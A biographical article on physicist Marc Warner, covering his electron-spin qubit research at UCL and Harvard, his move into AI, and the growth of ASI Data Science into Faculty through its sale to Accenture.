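# Marc Warner: from quantum physics research to chief executive of Faculty AI

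## Education and doctoral research on electron spins

Marc Warner is a British physicist who runs Faculty, an applied AI company. Since March 2026 he has also been chief technology officer of Accenture, the consultancy that bought Faculty. According to a profile in the New Statesman, he took a physics degree at Imperial College London, a doctorate at the London Centre for Nanotechnology and a research fellowship at Harvard before starting the company with two friends under the name ASI Data Science. He came to AI late, and his papers as a doctoral researcher are about magnetism in solids, mostly about how long an electron can hold a piece of information.

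Marc Warner worked in the physics department of University College London (UCL) and at the London Centre for Nanotechnology, a research institute that UCL shares with Imperial. His doctorate was in quantum computing and won the Stoneham Prize, according to Gresham College's *Dr Marc Warner*. The prize is named after Marshall Stoneham, a UCL physicist who co-authored several of Warner's papers. Warner still gave a UCL address in a paper of November 2012, and a year later he was at Harvard. His brother Ben, who is easy to confuse with him, also has a UCL doctorate and also worked at ASI Data Science. The Zebra Project's *Ben Warner* lists the same prize for Ben, but his subject was single-molecule spintronics, the use of spin in electronics at the scale of one molecule.

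### How a spin holds information

An electron acts like a very small bar magnet. In a magnetic field it has two basic states, one pointing along the field and one against it, and physicists call this magnetic property electron spin. One direction can stand for 0 and the other for 1, so a single electron can store an ordinary bit. It can also serve as a qubit, or quantum bit, because quantum mechanics allows a superposition of both states at once:

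cos(θ/2) |up⟩ + e^(iφ) sin(θ/2) |down⟩

The angle θ sets how much of each state the superposition contains. The angle φ is the phase, which sets how the two parts line up. Quantum algorithms work by making those parts reinforce or cancel, so a spin that has lost its phase is useless as a qubit even if θ has not changed.

Two lifetimes matter when storing information in an electron spin. T1 is how long the spin keeps its direction, and so how long it can store a classical bit. T2 is how long it keeps its phase, and so how long it can store a qubit. T2 can't exceed twice T1, because anything that flips the spin also scrambles its phase, and it is usually far shorter.

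Warner and his colleagues used pulsed spin resonance to measure these times. In his lecture notes *Spin qubits in silicon and diamond* (2015), Gavin Morley, who worked with Warner on most of these experiments, sums up magnetic resonance in three words: prepare, control, measure.

The experimenter puts the sample in a magnet and cools it, so that more spins settle into the lower-energy direction than the higher one. The surplus, as a fraction of all the spins, is tanh(hf/2kT), where f is the microwave frequency that flips a spin, T is the temperature, and h and k are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. At 9.7 GHz, the frequency of a standard machine, and 10 degrees above absolute zero (10 K), the surplus is only about 2%. The signal comes from this surplus, which is one reason the method needs an enormous number of spins.

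A microwave pulse then tips the spins through 90 degrees, into an equal superposition of up and down, and they start to rotate around the field. Each spin sits in slightly different surroundings, so some rotate faster than others, and they soon fan out until their signals cancel. A second pulse turns every spin through 180 degrees, which puts the fast ones as far behind the slow ones as they had been ahead. After a wait equal to the time between the pulses, the spins line up again and the sample gives off a burst of microwaves, called the echo.

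The echo undoes the effect of any difference between spins that stays constant during the experiment, but not the effect of changes that happen along the way. So the experimenter repeats the sequence with longer and longer waits and calculates T2 from how quickly the echo shrinks. Measuring T1 is simpler. The experimenter inverts the spins with a 180-degree pulse, waits, and checks how far they have recovered.

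### Bismuth atoms in silicon

In 2010, researchers favoured phosphorus in silicon as the host for electron-spin qubits. Its coherence time (T2), a measure of how long the spins keep their phase, had reached 14 milliseconds at 7 K, the longest of any electron spin in a solid at that time. Several designs for a quantum computer, though, called for two kinds of spin that respond to different microwave frequencies, so that a pulse could act on one kind without affecting the other. Bismuth looked like a good partner for phosphorus, but it is the largest and least soluble element in its chemical family, and nobody knew whether adding it to a silicon crystal would distort the lattice enough to destroy coherence.

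In *Initializing, manipulating and storing quantum information with bismuth dopants in silicon* (2010), Morley, Warner and colleagues reported flipping a bismuth atom's electron spin in 13 nanoseconds and measured a coherence time (T2) above 1 millisecond at 10 K. About 77,000 flips fit into 1 millisecond, a figure they round up to 100,000. This ratio matters more than either number alone because a qubit has to stay coherent through a long series of operations.

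The 1 millisecond T2 comes from fitting a curve that separates the effect of magnetic silicon nuclei from other causes of decay. About one silicon nucleus in twenty is magnetic, and at low temperature these nuclei wiped out the echo after roughly 0.6 milliseconds. Going by the visible echo alone, the count drops to around 46,000 flips, which is still plenty. The team expected that using silicon purified of its magnetic nuclei would remove this source of decay. Above 20 K, crystal vibrations limited T2 instead, by shortening T1.

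Bismuth also had the advantage of more spin states than phosphorus. An electron and a phosphorus nucleus each have two spin states, so a phosphorus atom has 2 × 2 = 4 combined states. A bismuth nucleus has a spin of 9/2, which gives it ten orientations, so a bismuth atom has 2 × 10 = 20. Using all twenty requires controlling the nucleus as well as the electron, and the team showed with radio pulses that this was feasible. They did this at 240 GHz in a much stronger magnet in Florida, where more than 95% of the electron spins lined up at 3 K. All of these measurements averaged over more than a trillion (10¹²) atoms, and nobody had yet read a single bismuth qubit.

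Warner is listed second on the paper. According to its contribution statement, he carried out the experiments at 9.7 GHz with Morley and Christopher Kay, and Morley did the analysis. Warner is not listed among those who interpreted the data or wrote the paper, which is a normal division of work for a doctoral student. The experiments he worked on mattered most for the paper's main results, since the 13-nanosecond flip and the T2 measurement both came from the 9.7 GHz machine.

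### A blue pigment as a qubit

The project Warner led used a more unusual material, copper phthalocyanine, a cheap blue pigment that has been used as a dye since the 1930s and is also an organic semiconductor. Each flat molecule has a copper atom at its centre with one unpaired electron, whose spin experimenters can address with microwaves. In March 2012, Warner presented the idea of using the material as a qubit to physicists in Boston, in a twelve-minute talk titled *Introducing copper phthalocyanine as a qubit* (Warner, Din and colleagues, 2012).

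By then he had already used the pigment's spin for a more practical purpose, studying organic solar cells made from blends of copper phthalocyanine and the carbon molecule C60. The current through such a cell depends on which way the flat phthalocyanine molecules lie. X-ray diffraction, the usual way to measure this, requires crystals, and the blends are too disordered to give a useful pattern. In *Spin-Based Diagnostic of Nanostructure in Copper Phthalocyanine–C60 Solar Cell Blends*, Warner, Mauthoor and colleagues (2012) used spin resonance instead. The copper electron's response to microwaves changes with the angle between the molecule and the magnetic field, so they rotated strips of film in the field, recorded how the signal changed, and compared the pattern with those from films whose structure they already knew.

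The molecules turned out to stand almost upright on the film, in small clusters. This orientation is wrong for a solar cell, because charge flows most easily along the film when it needs to flow through it. The authors concluded that blending had improved these cells by giving the two materials more shared surface, and that better alignment could improve them further. In the crystalline test films, where both methods work, the spread of angles from spin resonance closely matched the X-ray result (9 degrees against 11 in one film, 5 against 5 in the other). Warner was first author and one of three corresponding authors. The research also produced know-how useful for the qubit work, in growing these films, diluting the copper and reading the resulting spectra.

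The main result appeared in *Nature* in 2013 as *Potential for spin-based information processing in a thin-film molecular semiconductor*, with Warner again first author. *Blue could be the colour for quantum computers* (Johnston, 2013) described the sample as a film of about 1,000 molecular layers, in which the team mixed copper phthalocyanine with a version of the molecule that has hydrogen in place of the copper and so no unpaired electron. Copper molecules made up between 0.1% and 10% of the mixture. Spreading them out keeps their spins from disturbing one another. At 5 K, T1 was about a tenth of a second in the most dilute film, compared with about 10 microseconds at 10% copper.

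The paper's abstract gives a T1 of 59 milliseconds and a T2 of 2.6 microseconds at 5 K. At 80 K, just above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, T1 was 10 microseconds and T2 was 1 microsecond. Some web summaries, including Spintronics-Info's *Copper pthalocyanine (CuPc) may prove to be a useful spintronics material*, wrongly give the T2 at 5 K as 2.6 milliseconds. Johnston's figure of about 3 microseconds agrees with the abstract.

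The pigment's T2 of 2.6 microseconds was nearly 400 times shorter than that of bismuth in silicon. It was also shorter than that of the nitrogen-vacancy centre, a defect in diamond whose spin can be read with light. The paper compared the pigment with other magnetic molecules, and its T2 was longer than that of single-molecule magnets over the same range of temperatures. T2 was also more than a hundred times the length of the control pulses, which left time to manipulate the qubit before it lost coherence. The long T1 at 5 K suggested a less ambitious use, storing ordinary bits temporarily in devices made on plastic.

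The film was a large part of the argument because manufacturers already know how to lay down thin layers of organic semiconductor and build devices from them, whereas a qubit that exists only in a frozen solution or a loose crystal is hard to wire up. In the university news story *New material for quantum computing discovered out of the blue*, Fulford called this a significant advantage over similar materials. Chemists can also alter the molecule easily, and it absorbs visible light strongly, which could allow devices that combine light and spin.

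Press coverage focused on the pigment's use in money. Fulford mentioned that it is in the £5 note, Johnston opened with the same fact, and the *New York Times* ran the story too. The banknote does show that the pigment is cheap, but the long-lived spins were in a specially grown film, with as few as one copper molecule in a thousand, at temperatures far below room temperature. Warner's own claim was narrower than the headlines. He told Fulford that the dye had "more potential for quantum computing than many of the more exotic molecules" that others had considered, and said of quantum computers in general: "We just don't know how to build one yet." His biographies have continued to mention the coverage. HuffPost's *Dr Marc Warner*, written when he was running ASI Data Science, cites the prize, *Nature* and the *New York Times* together.

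### What later work made of it

Chemists began testing variants of the phthalocyanine molecule. In *Tuning of molecular qubits*, Bader, Winkler and van Slageren (2016) compared versions with different metals, attachments and solvents, and recorded T1 values of up to 2 seconds. They found that coherence lasts longer when the unpaired electron's orbital overlaps less with its surroundings. In the same year, Atzori, Tesi and colleagues reported a T2 of about 1 microsecond at room temperature in vanadyl phthalocyanine, which has vanadium and oxygen where Warner's molecule has copper. Warner's film had to be cooled to 80 K to match that. So phthalocyanines remained a promising choice, though the copper version was probably not the best of them.

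The explanation of what limits T2, the time for which spins keep their phase, has held up less well. At 5 K, the spins in the 2013 film kept their direction more than 20,000 times longer than their phase, so changes in direction could not account for the loss of phase. The disturbance had to come from something nearby, and the two candidates were the magnetic nuclei in the molecules and the electron spins on other copper atoms.

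In *Exploring the mechanisms of transverse relaxation of copper(II)-phthalocyanine spin qubits*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2025), a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to separate the sources of disturbance. They diluted the pigment in two hosts, one with nickel at the centre of each molecule and one with hydrogen, measured the echoes, and simulated each source separately. In the hydrogen host, with roughly one copper molecule in fifty, T2 at 5 K was 0.3 microseconds, a decay rate of about 3.3 per microsecond. In the simulations, nuclei contributed only 0.09 per microsecond and electron spins about 3.4, essentially the whole rate. The simulation matched the measurement less closely in the nickel host (a predicted 1.6 against a measured 1.0), but electron spins still contributed more than nuclei.

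Neighbouring electron spins disturb the spin being studied in two ways that the echo can't correct. The 180-degree pulse flips some of the neighbouring copper spins along with the one being studied, so their effect on it doesn't reverse and can't cancel out. Other neighbours respond to different frequencies, so the pulse doesn't flip them, but they change during the wait, and so does the field they produce.

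Li and colleagues criticized earlier models of the surroundings, citing Warner's 2013 paper as one of two examples. They wrote that the models were simplified, lacked quantitative checks against experiment, and did not determine how many electron spins the samples contained. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it does not affect the measured times. The 2013 team plainly understood that copper spins disturb each other, because they diluted them, and Li and colleagues also cite the paper for that point.

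The new ranking may also not apply fully to Warner's most dilute film. The MIT team found that the electron contribution grows roughly in proportion to the amount of copper. Scaling their figure for the hydrogen host down to one molecule in a thousand gives about 0.17 per microsecond, compared with 0.09 for the nuclei. Together these give a T2 of around 4 microseconds, not far from the 3 or so that the 2013 team measured, with the nuclei responsible for about a third of the loss. This is only a rough estimate, since the MIT samples were powders with a different crystal packing, but it suggests that nuclei matter more as the copper becomes more dilute.

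In a companion paper, *Quantum Sensing of Copper-Phthalocyanine Electron Spins via NV Relaxometry*, the same group (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the pigment undiluted and at room temperature, which is closer to how people encounter it. They placed a 27-nanometre film of it on a diamond and detected its magnetic noise with nitrogen-vacancy centres just below the diamond's surface. Warner had moved on to the same kind of sensor at Harvard. The pigment's spins kept a steady state for about 2 nanoseconds, less time than the 13-nanosecond pulse that flipped a bismuth spin in 2010. Interactions between electron spins were again the main reason the state didn't last longer.

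## The Harvard fellowship and the move into data science

At University College London (UCL), Warner had studied how long a spin could hold information. At Harvard he used the spin of a nitrogen-vacancy centre in diamond to detect other spins. His biographies describe him in this period as a Marie Curie Fellow in physics at Harvard, though the EU funded the fellowship. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists an "international outgoing fellowship" worth €271,943.70, with UCL as the coordinator. Grants of this type sent researchers to laboratories outside Europe so that they could bring expertise back. The two partners were Amir Yacoby's group at Harvard and the Bramwell group at the London Centre for Nanotechnology.

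The project ran from 1 September 2012 to 31 August 2015, according to Up2Europe's *Measuring Magnetic Monopoles Using Quantum Metrology in Diamond*. The database entry doesn't name the researcher, but it was almost certainly Warner. CORDIS's *Periodic Report Summary 1* lists a 2014 paper from Yacoby's group as the project's main result, and the paper's acknowledgements mention a Marie Curie Fellowship for only one of its nine authors, Warner.

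The project originally aimed to build a diamond sensor that could detect single magnetic monopoles in crystals known as spin ice. Every ordinary magnet has both a north and a south pole, but in spin ice, disturbances in the pattern of atomic magnets can move around like separate poles, or monopoles.

### Imaging single dark spins

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) works because a spin's resonance frequency depends on the magnetic field around it. When the field varies from place to place, a signal's frequency shows where it came from. The image is sharper when the field changes more steeply across space, but a hospital scanner's magnets can't make it change steeply enough to show anything smaller than tens of micrometres. The scanner's coils also need many spins to detect a signal.

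Other groups had already reached the nanometre scale, but only at very low temperatures or with "bright" spins, whose state shows in the light they give off. Nearly all the spins worth imaging are "dark", meaning they give off no such light. In *Subnanometre resolution in three-dimensional magnetic resonance imaging of individual dark spins*, Grinolds, Warner and colleagues (2014) showed how to image dark electron spins at room temperature.

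Their sensor was a single nitrogen-vacancy centre about 10 nanometres (nm) below the surface of a diamond. A green laser puts the centre's spin into a known state, microwaves control the spin, and the brightness of the centre's fluorescence shows the spin's final state. At that depth, the magnetic field of a single electron near the surface is strong enough to affect the spin.

On its own, the centre can detect that dark spins are nearby but not where they are. To locate them, the team moved a magnetic tip around within 100 nm of the diamond. The tip's field changes so steeply with distance that a radio pulse of a given frequency flips only the dark spins in a thin slice of space where the field has the right strength, and this slice moves with the tip.

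The team next had to make the sensor respond only to the spins in the slice. They ran an echo sequence on the sensor, much like the ones in Warner's doctoral work, which would normally cancel the constant fields of nearby dark spins. But when they flipped the sensor halfway through, they also flipped the dark spins in the slice with a radio pulse. The field from those spins reversed at the same time as the sensor, so its effect in the second half added to its effect in the first. The pulse didn't flip the other dark spins, so their effect cancelled as usual. Accidental flipping of neighbouring spins is one of the things that spoil the echo in copper phthalocyanine, but here the team flipped spins deliberately and used the result as their signal.

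A remaining problem was that at room temperature a dark spin is about as likely to point up as down, so it shifts the sensor's phase by +φ in one run and by −φ in another, which averages to zero. Measuring cos φ avoids this because it is the same for both. Because a single electron's spin can give only two results, the signal also oscillates cleanly as the wait gets longer, whereas the signal from a classical magnet, which could take any value in between, would fade. The researchers estimated that this improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.9.

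To make the map, the team scanned the tip and recorded the sensor's brightness at each position. They also tracked how the tip changed the sensor's own resonance frequency, and used this to work out the image a dark spin would produce if it sat exactly where the sensor was. The offset between this reference image and the real one gave the dark spin's position. This method didn't rely on a theoretical model of the tip's field.

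### How fine the image is

The smallest distance the method can resolve is

1/(τγ|∇B|)

where τ is the time the spin spends building up phase, γ is how much its frequency changes with the field (2.8 MHz per gauss for an electron), and ∇B is how steeply the tip's field changes with distance. In a test on the sensor itself, τ was 450 nanoseconds and the gradient was 2.4 gauss per nm. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3 turns of phase per nm, so moving the tip by 0.33 nm changes the phase by one full turn.

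As the tip moved, the team saw bright and dim fringes 3.3 ångströms (0.33 nm) apart. The fringes show that the apparatus was steady enough to resolve steps about the size of an atom. They are not an independent check of the formula, because the team calculated the gradient from the fringe spacing.

Dark spins lose their phase sooner, after about 150 nanoseconds, so the same gradient would resolve only about 1 nm. Bringing the tip closer raised the gradient to at least 12 gauss per nm. The formula gives a resolution of 0.2 nm for a dark spin at that gradient, but vibrations limited the equipment to 0.25 nm.

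The best resolution in images of individual dark spins was 0.8 nm horizontally and 1.5 nm vertically, with uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.6 nm. These figures come from different spins near different sensors, although the paper's abstract gives them together. The team located the spin with the 1.5 nm figure in three dimensions, about 7.4 nm from its sensor.

Physicists already knew that something nearby disturbed shallow nitrogen-vacancy centres in diamond sensors, and the maps also located the source. Grinolds and colleagues detected dark spins near more than 60% of the centres they measured in three diamond samples. They mapped the spins around two of the centres in detail and found them 10 and 14 nm above the sensor, roughly where the diamond's surface should be. One map showed a flat layer of spins, with about one unpaired electron for every two square nanometres.

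The researchers concluded that most of the dark spins near shallow centres lie on the surface, although they had mapped only two centres in detail, a small sample for such a general claim. An obvious remedy was to treat the surface chemically so that it has fewer unpaired electrons. They also proposed using the surface spins to amplify the signal from a sample placed on top.

All the spins in these images belonged to the diamond. The project's progress report describes the resolution as good enough to image individual protein molecules. That may be right, but the team had not yet imaged one.

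According to the contribution statement, Warner, Grinolds and Yacoby conceived the basic principles of the method. Grinolds, Yacoby and two others built the microscope, and Grinolds and Yacoby ran the experiments and analysed the data with input from everyone. Warner also helped to write the paper. In the bismuth experiments, by contrast, he had taken measurements that others interpreted.

### The unfinished monopole project

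The researchers had planned to prepare the sensors in entangled and "squeezed" states, which use quantum effects to reduce measurement noise. CORDIS reports that they dropped this plan because an ordinary nitrogen-vacancy centre was already precise enough to detect a monopole, and the extra complexity would have got in the way.

The harder problem turned out to be getting a sample close enough to the sensor. They had hoped to put the nitrogen-vacancy centre in a sharp diamond tip, but making the tip shortened the centre's T2, which reduced its sensitivity. Instead, they left the diamond whole and put the magnetic sample on a quartz tip. This required a new way of making tips, which other groups had adopted by the time of the report. The test sample was permalloy, a common magnetic alloy. They had not yet made the monopole measurements, which the report described as the goal of "the next year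 of work".

That would have been the project's last year, and by then Warner was thinking about leaving. According to the New Statesman, ASI Data Science launched in August 2015, the month the project ended. Warner still had ties to physics that November, when the conference organiser Big Data Week introduced him as ASI's chief executive, an associate of Harvard's physics department and a visiting researcher at the London Centre for Nanotechnology.

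### Why Warner left physics

Warner gave the fullest account of the change to the New Statesman in 2021. He became interested in AI in the early 2010s through AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He mentioned what the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing before his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Warner thought the subject was important and understudied. He also thought AI was "magical" and assumed the mathematics would be too hard for him, even with a doctorate in physics.

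A textbook Warner read while at Harvard changed his mind. He found that the mathematics was similar to what physicists use, and in some ways easier to master. According to the magazine, he began researching AI at Harvard, though his own account sounds more like private study.

In 2014 he had to choose between quantum computing research and AI. He had come across US programmes that turned people with doctorates into commercial data scientists, and thought setting one up would be good for the world and keep him busy while he considered what he called "bigger picture things". He didn't name the programmes, but one American example is The Data Incubator. Society for Science's *Alumni to watch* describes it as an eight-week course for 50 people with master's degrees or doctorates, paid for by the employers who hire them. It received about 2,000 applications a quarter.

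Warner never really made the bigger decision. He had started the company with Andrew Brookes, a friend from secondary school, and Angie Ma, whom he met during his doctorate, and he enjoyed working with them. He said "it basically came down to loyalty to friends".

On this account, Warner learned about AI because he was concerned about its safety, but he didn't claim that this was why he ran a company that trained data scientists. The company began as something to do in the meantime, and he stayed because of the people.

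Warner told this story in 2021, six or seven years after the event, but earlier sources support parts of it. While the company was still called ASI, he told O'Reilly, the technology publisher, that a general intelligence created "in a safe and beneficial manner" could be the last problem humanity ever has to solve. So he was already interested in very powerful AI, and in whether it would be safe, before he told the story in 2021, by which time the subject was better known. His remark doesn't confirm that Bostrom was the source of this interest, or that it began at Harvard.

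Biographies from his time at the company give a different motive. HuffPost says he founded ASI in the belief that "AI should be for everyone", and O'Reilly's *Marc Warner*, written for a 2018 conference, says nearly the same about extending the benefits of AI to everyone. Neither these nor the 2015 Big Data Week biography mentions AI safety, Bostrom or friendship. This isn't strong evidence against the later account, because a company is unlikely to admit in a short biography for potential clients that it started as a stopgap.

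Anglofuturism's *Marc Warner on AI, State Capacity, and Britain's Technological Future* (2025) gives a grander account, in which Warner moved to AI because he believed it would be the most important science of the 21st century. This is consistent with his thinking the subject important, but it makes the move sound more deliberate than he did in 2021. The 2021 account is probably closer to the truth, since people rarely invent a story in which they drifted into their career. Warner is still the only source for the textbook and the loyalty to friends.

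### What carried over from physics

Mathematics is the one skill that Warner says carried over. He returned to the point in a public lecture, *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* (Warner, 2023), where he recalled that machine learning had seemed mysterious when he began learning about it. He explained it with a deliberately simple example, in which a computer has the weights and tooth lengths of some cats and dogs, plotted on a graph. The computer guesses a line between the two groups, checks how many animals fall on the wrong side, and adjusts the line until the groups separate. A neural network does the same with many more measurements and a much more complicated boundary. This process would be familiar to someone from a spin resonance laboratory, where physicists get values such as T2 by adjusting a curve until it fits the data.

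The spin physics itself seems to have been useful mainly as a credential. His biographies don't connect any of the company's work to quantum sensing.

Scientists lacked commercial knowledge. Michael Li, who founded The Data Incubator after moving from academic science into data science himself, told Society for Science that people with academic backgrounds struggle to translate their experience into something more worldly. Employers in London needed help too. An organiser of a fellowship there told Gradient Flow that American technology giants had already embraced data science, but that in London the organisers had to work out with companies which problems were suitable. In 2021 Warner made a similar point about AI in general, telling the New Statesman that clients had to choose the right problem and get their organisation to use the result, as well as build good models.

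## Building ASI Data Science and Faculty, and the sale to Accenture

Warner started the company with two friends, Angie Ma and Andrew Brookes. Ma has a doctorate in physics and applied optics from UCL. Brookes has a master's degree in computer science from Warwick and had led an engineering team at the investment firm BlackRock. According to Faculty's *Putting AI to work for the world*, Ma started the fellowship, which retrains people with science doctorates as commercial data scientists, and Brookes developed the core of the company's main software product.

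*LCN Scientists launch Data Science Fellowship*, published by the London Centre for Nanotechnology before January 2016, names Daniel Hulme, a computer science lecturer at UCL, as the third founder. Later accounts name Brookes instead. Perhaps Hulme helped to set up the fellowship but didn't stay to build the business, though that is a guess.

Accounts also disagree about when the company began. Its own biographies give 2014, while the New Statesman gives August 2015. *Company Overview for FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED (08873131)*, from the official register at Companies House, shows that it was incorporated on 3 February 2014 as Advanced Skills Initiative Limited, which explains the initials ASI. Donnelly (2017), in *39. ASI Data Science*, also gives February 2014. The first fellowship ran that year too, according to a review by one of its fellows, Pascal Bugnion, on SwitchUp, a site that compares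 training courses.

For the company's first eighteen months, Warner still held a Marie Curie fellowship to look for magnetic monopoles. The fellowship ended in August 2015, so he may have begun working on the company full time then.

### How the fellowship worked

Ma told Gradient Flow that there were about ten times as many new PhDs and postdocs as professorial jobs, and that companies were short of analytical people. But companies hesitated to hire physicists, because a bad hire is expensive and they couldn't tell whether someone good at physics would be good at anything they needed.

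In its call for the May 2016 intake, which survives as Interesting Talks' *ASI Data Science & Engineering Fellowship*, ASI told applicants that a doctorate teaches 90% of the skills a data scientist needs and that eight weeks of full-time training would supply the rest. The 90% figure is a slogan, and Ma was less flattering in the interview, saying that academics tend to use antiquated tools on esoteric problems and that soft skills often decided whether a company hired someone.

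The programme took people who had or were finishing a doctorate in a quantitative subject, and later also took master's graduates. It ran three times a year. A fellow who blogs as mdommett applied in November 2018, had a Skype interview about his motivation, experience and interests, and started in January with 18 others. By 2021 the company accepted one applicant in ten, according to the New Statesman. With three intakes of about 20, that would mean about 600 applicants a year.

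In the first week, companies pitched projects to the fellows, who listed their preferences, and the organisers matched fellows to projects. Faculty's *Data science novice to AI artisan* describes a second week of technical training followed by six weeks at the host company. In 2016, the training had instead been spread out alongside the project. The curriculum ranged from database design to deep learning, and fellows regularly practised giving presentations. The fellowship ended with Demo Day, when fellows presented their results to an audience that had grown to more than 400 by 2019.

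Fellows paid nothing. Bugnion wrote that ASI made its money by charging companies a recruitment fee for each fellow they hired. This gave ASI a good reason to be selective, since it earned little from a fellow nobody hired. The host company could watch a fellow work on a real problem for weeks before deciding whether to make an offer. A fellow from 2016 recalled that most of the group received offers from their host companies, and that ASI arranged interviews for the others. However, SwitchUp has only three reviews, all with top marks and from people who found jobs, so they are weak evidence of how the typical fellow did.

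The programme also let ASI hire the best data scientists among the fellows, according to the New Statesman. ASI had already trained these candidates and seen their work, whereas most consultancies choose staff from CVs and interviews.

### From training to consulting and software

Fellowship projects were already small consulting jobs, in which a scientist spent six weeks on a client's problem, so ASI could easily start selling the same work done by permanent staff. According to HuffPost, about two years after its founding ASI had expanded from "a small fellowship scheme" into software, training, projects and advice, and Warner had led more than 50 projects for clients including easyJet, Siemens and the NHS.

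ASI's consulting work led it to develop software. By May 2017 its data scientists had built SherlockML, a platform for storing and processing data and sharing analyses, which they used every day. In Faculty's *hello world* (2019), Warner described the company's growth in the same order, from the fellowship to strategy and training, a research programme on AI safety, and the platform.

The figures below come from the company, its investors and short profiles. In a statement on the sale from Apax (2026), the company's largest investor, an early backer remembers a team of around ten in January 2016. Faculty published the 2019 figures when it changed its name.

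| Date | Staff | Projects | Fellowship alumni | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | | | 50 | London Centre for Nanotechnology |
| January 2016 | about 10 | | | Apax |
| About 2016 | more than 40 | more than 50 | | HuffPost |
| May 2017 | | more than 150 | | Donnelly |
| February 2019 | | more than 300 | more than 250 | Faculty |
| January 2026 | more than 400 | | | Apax |

The two staff figures for 2016 are hard to reconcile unless the company quadrupled its headcount within months of its first outside investment, or the two were counted differently. The fellowship continued as the rest of the business outgrew it, and the company says the programme now has more than 425 alumni.

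### The propaganda detector

In February 2018 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, announced a tool it had developed with ASI to detect videos made by Daesh (Islamic State). The department paid ASI £600,000 (Flood, 2018), a large contract for a company that had raised only £1.5 million from investors by May 2017.

The tool was for smaller websites. Big platforms had already built their own detectors, but Daesh supporters used more than 400 platforms in 2017, 145 of them new in the second half of the year. ASI trained a machine learning model on over 1,000 Daesh videos to identify likely propaganda videos by their sound and pictures. Any site could run the model during upload, before anyone saw the video.

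The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* reported that the tool detected 94% of Daesh propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". The first figure is the share of propaganda videos that the tool catches. The second reflects false alarms, as the tool would send only 50 out of a million randomly chosen videos (0.005%) to a person for checking. Some of the press confused the two. The headline of Business Insider's *The UK government has developed AI so powerful* put the share of propaganda videos blocked at 99.99% instead of 94%.

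The tool's usefulness depends on how many of the uploaded videos are propaganda. If a site receives a million videos and 100 are propaganda, the tool catches 94, misses 6 and raises about 50 false alarms, so about two in three flagged videos are propaganda. If only 10 of the million are propaganda, it catches about 9 and still raises about 50 false alarms, so five in six flagged videos are false alarms. At about 53 propaganda videos per million, half of the flagged videos are propaganda.

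Even in the worse case, a moderator would have to check only about 60 videos in every million, which is easily manageable. A site that automatically blocked every flagged video would mostly block people who had done nothing wrong. ASI's plan avoided this by sending doubtful cases to human moderators.

"Accuracy" is also a poor word for the second figure. If 10 videos in a million were propaganda, a program that let every video through would be right 99.999% of the time, making it more "accurate" than ASI's. The 94% figure is the evidence that the tool detects propaganda.

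The weak point is the test behind these numbers, since the announcement doesn't give the number of videos in it or how the testers chose them. Even with no false alarms, the testers would have needed about 60,000 harmless videos to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 50 per million. The 94% also applies to the propaganda of the time, and its makers could change their style once they knew about the detector.

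Amber Rudd, then home secretary, told the BBC that she might legally require websites to use the tool, according to Flood. The Home Office planned to share the method with smaller companies, and Rudd went to Silicon Valley that week to promote the tool.

### The new name and the investors

ASI Data Science became Faculty in February 2019, changing its legal name on 4 February and its brand on 7 February. Warner wrote that the company wanted a name that matched its vision and better represented its work. He described a faculty as both a community and a source of "human expertise and machine intelligence". The old legal name, Advanced Skills Initiative, described a training scheme, which by then was only one part of the business.

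The company's first known outside money came in January 2016 from the London venture capital firm LocalGlobe and other early investors. Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, was a backer by May 2017. According to TechCrunch's *British AI startup Faculty raises $42.5M growth round* (2021), he also gave the company about $434,000 in Ether in January 2018 and about $316,000 in Bitcoin in March 2020.

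In November 2019 GMG Ventures, which invests for the owner of the Guardian newspaper, put £1.3 million into Faculty. The round reportedly valued the company at £80 million, according to Armitage (2020) in *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm*. Companies House's *Filing history for FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED (08873131)* dates a share issue to 5 November, the same day Warner and Ma stopped being "persons with significant control", which in UK law usually means people with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Warner still ran the company, but from then on he probably owned no more than a quarter of it.

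The largest round came in May 2021, when Faculty (2021) announced £30 million from the Apax Digital Fund, part of the private equity firm Apax. This brought the total raised to nearly £40 million. Apax was already a client of Faculty, which had by then worked with more than 230 customers. Faculty planned to use the money to expand abroad and create over 400 jobs, but it had only about 400 staff when it was sold, so its workforce grew by less than planned.

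In 2021, Faculty sold what it called "AI as a Service", meaning AI systems adapted to each customer, with continuing training and support. The New Statesman observed that year that even Faculty relied on large numbers of highly educated engineers to deliver its products.

Frontier, the software that followed, was an attempt to depend on them less. Faculty calls it "decision intelligence". It connects a client's data, AI models and business processes in one system, and includes simulation and optimisation tools so that managers can compare the likely results of different choices. Drug companies have been an important market, and Faculty and Accenture have worked with Novartis on planning clinical trials. Apax says Faculty has changed from a service provider into a business with software "at its core". As an investor, Apax has a reason to prefer that description, because a software business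 can grow without hiring staff at the same rate.

### The sale to Accenture

UKTN's *UK AI business Faculty acquired by Accenture* dates the two companies' collaboration to December 2023, when Accenture became a preferred firm for installing Frontier at clients. On 6 January 2026, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) described the deal as part of Accenture's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. Accenture (2026) announced the completion of the purchase on 16 March. More than 400 Faculty staff moved to Accenture, and Frontier joined its products.

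The companies did not disclose the price. The widely repeated figure of more than $1 billion comes from Faculty's investors. On the day of the announcement, Mark Beith, a partner at Apax Digital, listed "becoming a unicorn" (a start-up worth over $1 billion) among the company's achievements. Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026) credits the valuation to a Financial Times report that cited Apax Digital and another investor, Mercuri. BusinessCloud (2026) then reported "a deal worth more than $1 billion" as fact.

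The investors should know the price, but they also benefit from being known for backing unicorns. If they are right, Accenture paid at least £740 million, which is more than nine times the value reported in 2019 and about 18 times Faculty's revenue of £41.7 million in the year to March 2025. Faculty made a pre-tax loss of £3.8 million that year, but its revenue rose 29%. Accenture presumably paid for that growth and for people who are hard to hire.

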